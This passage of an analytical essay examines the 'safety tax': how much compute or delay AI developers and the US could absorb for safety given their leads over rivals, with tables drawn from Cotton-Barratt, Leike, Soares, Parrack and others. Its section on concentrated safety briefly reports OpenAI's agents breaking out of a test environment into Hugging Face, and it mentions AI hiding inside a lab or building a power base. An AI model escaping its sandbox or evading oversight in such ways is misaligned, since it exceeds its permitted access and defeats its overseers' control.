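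By this logic, a careful leader that uses up all but a few weeks of its lead may encourage the developers behind it to cut corners. A leader six months ahead could absorb a 30% tax with much less of that risk. But the model has everyone choose once and at the same time, so no one can respond to a rival slowing down. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and the evidence that safety improves with compute in this way comes from a few benchmarks.

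### Paying once, at a peak or permanently

How large a tax developers can absorb also depends on how long it lasts. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that stay solved from problems that keep coming back. Once builders learn to use fire-resistant materials, they can use them in ever larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security needs continual work, because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack. Many problems mix the two, requiring a large effort followed by a small permanent one.

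Jensen and colleagues' equations can produce each shape. Suppose a developer starts with 10% of its compute on safety, its total compute grows fivefold a year, and α and β are both 0.5. The table shows the share of compute it later needs to devote to safety to keep its safety constant.

| θ | At the start | After one year | After two years | Lag after two years at G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 5 days |
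| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 24 days |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 57% | 6.3 months |

A three-month lead is enough to absorb the tax indefinitely in the first two rows, but in the last row it runs out soon after the first year. Two developers could face the same 10% tax today, and one of them could be on a path where no developer could absorb it.

In his post, Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as an overhead, meaning spending on safety relative to spending on capability, so it can exceed 100%. He suggests that a tax that never rises above 0.1% would be relatively easy to coordinate, while a thousandfold tax would need very serious coordination. At G = 5, a steady 0.1% overhead delays progress by about five hours, and a steady thousandfold overhead delays it by more than four years.

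He guesses that how high the tax peaks matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the permanent tax is. For a single developer relying on its lead, duration matters more than that order suggests. A temporary tax can't set a developer back by more than the tax's own length, because the developer keeps the models it already has, so a developer can absorb even a total stop if it is shorter than its lead. A permanent 90% tax at G = 5 sets a developer back 17 months, but a 90% tax that lasts three months sets it back three months at most.

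Timing matters because a developer can use up its lead too early. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause a catastrophe, since they would struggle to build an independent power base or to hide inside a laboratory looking for them. By the time AI is far more capable than people, researchers and their AI systems will have worked out much of the theory of making it safe. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, because capability progress is easier to score automatically.

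This forecast relies on AI later becoming good at the less measurable parts of safety research. Will Aldred, a commenter, doubted that it would, and put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40%. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research needs only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can test, though he said he was not very confident in the overall picture. If the forecast is right, a developer that uses its whole lead on today's models will have none left when the tax is highest, unless it can rebuild the lead first.

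### Ten percent or ten times

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives two answers, depending on what the taxed system is for. Customers who buy access to a model through an interface can easily switch suppliers, so a developer that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them over time. That limit is much lower than the 19% or more in the first table because Leike was thinking about prices, while the table is about dates.

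His limit assumes that everyone's models are about equally capable. A developer with a better model can charge more or accept a lower margin, as OpenAI appears to be doing with its roughly 20% monitoring overhead. The low limit is most convincing for developers in the middle of the market, which don't have a better model to sell.

For AI that does alignment research, Leike calculates the tax relative to the cost of that research. If untaxed alignment work costs 1% as much as developing the new model, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%. At G = 5, an 11% overhead on development causes a lag of 24 days, compared with two days for 1%. A tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable when the taxed work is such a small share of the development cost.

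The conclusion depends on the 1% figure. If the untaxed work cost 10% as much as the model, the same tax would raise the overhead to 110% and the lag to five and a half months. Leike also warns that the taxes would compound if each generation of models were more heavily taxed than the last. He thinks the size of the tax hardly matters if alignment needs only one great discovery, as long as humanity can raise the money for it in time.

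*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies similar arithmetic to ordinary work, and proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such agents cost ten times as much and did 1% of the work, the overhead would be 9%, or a lag of 20 days at G = 5. If they cost a hundred times as much, the overhead would be 99%, or a lag of about five months. Someone would have to list the dangerous tasks beforehand. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, which suggests that the list would have to include much of a developer's own testing.

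### More than a year

Soares's requirement, a lead of more than a year, is far stricter. In a note added to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, he and Yudkowsky expect the first developers of AGI to repeatedly discover that they have to stop and rebuild large parts of the system. A careful group's lead should come from a large advantage in resources and, in part, from unpublished ideas, and the group needs security good enough to keep those ideas secret.

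A one-year lead is enough to absorb an 80% tax on compute at G = 5. Soares has delays in mind instead, and two six-month redesigns, one after the other, would use up the whole lead. He also warns against treating symptoms. A team with good alarms can keep patching whatever sets them off until they stop, and still have an unsafe system. Fixing the underlying cause usually takes longer.

The overheads measured so far are much smaller. Anthropic's classifiers against misuse now add about 1% to inference compute, and no published safety measure has forced a developer to rebuild a model from the start. Soares could answer that such filters treat symptoms, and that his list concerns systems more capable than today's. The comparison with measured leads is harder to dispute. No US developer has a year's lead over its nearest US rival, so by his standard none could do the work alone.

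### Nine times the compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that slowing down is wise on safety grounds and asks whether the United States as a whole could absorb the slowdown. He argues that the real US advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research.

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute differ, mostly because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, including chips used for deployment. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten. ChinaTalk cites a ratio of 16 from the Institute for Progress that compares leading laboratories,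 although 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same number to the two countries. Parrack estimates that one leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

The table shows how much compute the US side could give up before the two sides had equal amounts, and how long a lead the compute ratio would produce if only compute mattered.

| What is compared | Ratio | Share the US side could give up | Lead at G = 5 | Lead at G = 15 |
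|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory each (Parrack) | 3.5 | 71% | 9 months | 6 months |
| Countries (RAND) | 6.4 | 84% | 14 months | 8 months |
| Countries (The Freedom Frequency) | 7 | 86% | 15 months | 9 months |
| Countries (Parrack) | 9 | 89% | 16 months | 10 months |
| Countries (Astral Codex Ten) | 10 | 90% | 17 months | 10 months |
| Leading laboratories (ChinaTalk) | 16 | 94% | 21 months | 12 months |

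Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI, which is almost exactly the square root of 3.5, as in Gan's model. A US laboratory with that advantage that had used up its lead could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its compute and use the other 71% for safety and security. If it kept twice the Chinese laboratory's research compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% for safety.

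A compute advantage therefore lets a developer absorb a larger tax than a measured lead does. A developer can use its lead only once, but extra compute lets it match a rival's speed year after year despite a heavy tax. The 71% ceiling applies only if the compute ratio with the rival stays as it is now, and Parrack lists three ways it could worsen. China might pool its compute while the United States could not, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

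Chinese pooling of compute could greatly reduce the tax that US developers can absorb. On RAND's shares, if China gave its whole 12% of compute to one project while five US developers split 77% evenly, each US developer would have 15%. That is only 1.3 times the Chinese project's share, so each could give up 22% of its compute before losing its lead. This is a rough illustration, because the real US split is less even and much US compute is outside frontier laboratories.

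Parrack also suggests that moving more slowly might not delay developers overall, because safety failures cause delays too. He says forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, though it is unknown whether a steadier pace would have prevented those setbacks. His point about espionage is stronger. A rival that steals a model's weights can erase a developer's lead overnight, so time spent securing the weights protects whatever lead is left.

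ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. It considers two kinds of slowdown. Limiting research inputs, for example with a cap on compute, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This fits the formula, in which halving US research compute would set the US back 5.2 months at G = 5 and 3.1 at G = 15, leaving four to six months of a nine-month lead. Waiting longer before release would probably sustain the true lead, because followers would have less to copy.

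### Many years

The AI Futures Project thinks no lead is long enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small needs "many years of slowdown", and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so international coordination is likely to be necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

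By the inverse formula, a developer that gave up 99.2% of its compute at G = 5 would fall three years behind. A tax that large amounts to stopping, so a developer could bear it only if everyone else stopped too.

Amodei asks for less. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But by his own estimate of the US lead over China, a delay that long would use up the whole lead and perhaps another year. He proposes lengthening the lead with export controls and measures against distillation, while seeking some global coordination.

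Neither side shows how it reached its number. Lifland's is his group's judgment that aligning superintelligence is more than a year or two away, even with AI's help. The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Less time may still be useful. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary success in restraining AI could make a significant difference. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a plan for a developer with a lead of one to twelve months, but warns that such a lead doesn't provide enough resources to ensure a high degree of safety.

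### What the disagreement turns on

The positions differ first on how much safety work is needed. Parrack and ChinaTalk consider how far the United States can slow down without losing, but leave open whether that would be far enough. ChinaTalk could be right that the United States can halve its research budget without losing, even if Lifland is right that this would not make superintelligence safe. Cotton-Barratt represents this uncertainty with a set of contours, each showing the tax that keeps risk below some level, rather than one curve separating safe from unsafe. For a well-understood technology, the contours are close together, and a slightly higher tax greatly reduces risk. For AI they may be far apart, so a 10% tax might leave almost no risk or a great deal.

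The tax a developer can absorb also depends on whether extra compute can do the safety work. If it can, a developer should prefer a permanent tax to a pause that causes the same lag. But suppose a developer has a three-month lead and half of a year's safety work is serial, like Soares's redesigns. The serial half would take six months even with unlimited compute, so a ninefold advantage in chips would not be enough to keep the lead. Starting early would help, because serial work done before a race becomes tight uses up no lead. Leike gives similar advice for automated alignment research.

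People also disagree about how much harm losing the lead would do. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said of a six- to nine-month lead over China that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic, in a post on what 2028 might look like, argues that the United States and its allies will set the rules for AI only if they keep their compute advantage. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* adds that a lead also matters for safety, because developers in a tight race feel forced to abandon caution. On that view, even a developer that cares only about safety should use its lead sparingly.

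Parrack thinks losing a few months matters less because much of AI's value comes from running it. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that with about 6% of its own and would have 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment. Even with equally good models, it could run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. This argument applies to a country but not to a single company, whose US rivals can buy similar chips. For a company, the loss may be mostly commercial. Zvi notes that Amodei himself admits Anthropic could still influence the industry's safety standards from second place.

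In practice, the size of tax that policymakers would accept may depend on their fears as much as on measurement. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer, and she infers from their policies that they want as large a lead as possible. She argues that many of the worries people cite, such as China's electricity supply, have little bearing on frontier models during a slowdown. If policymakers always want a longer lead, they will judge any tax too large, whatever the formula gives.
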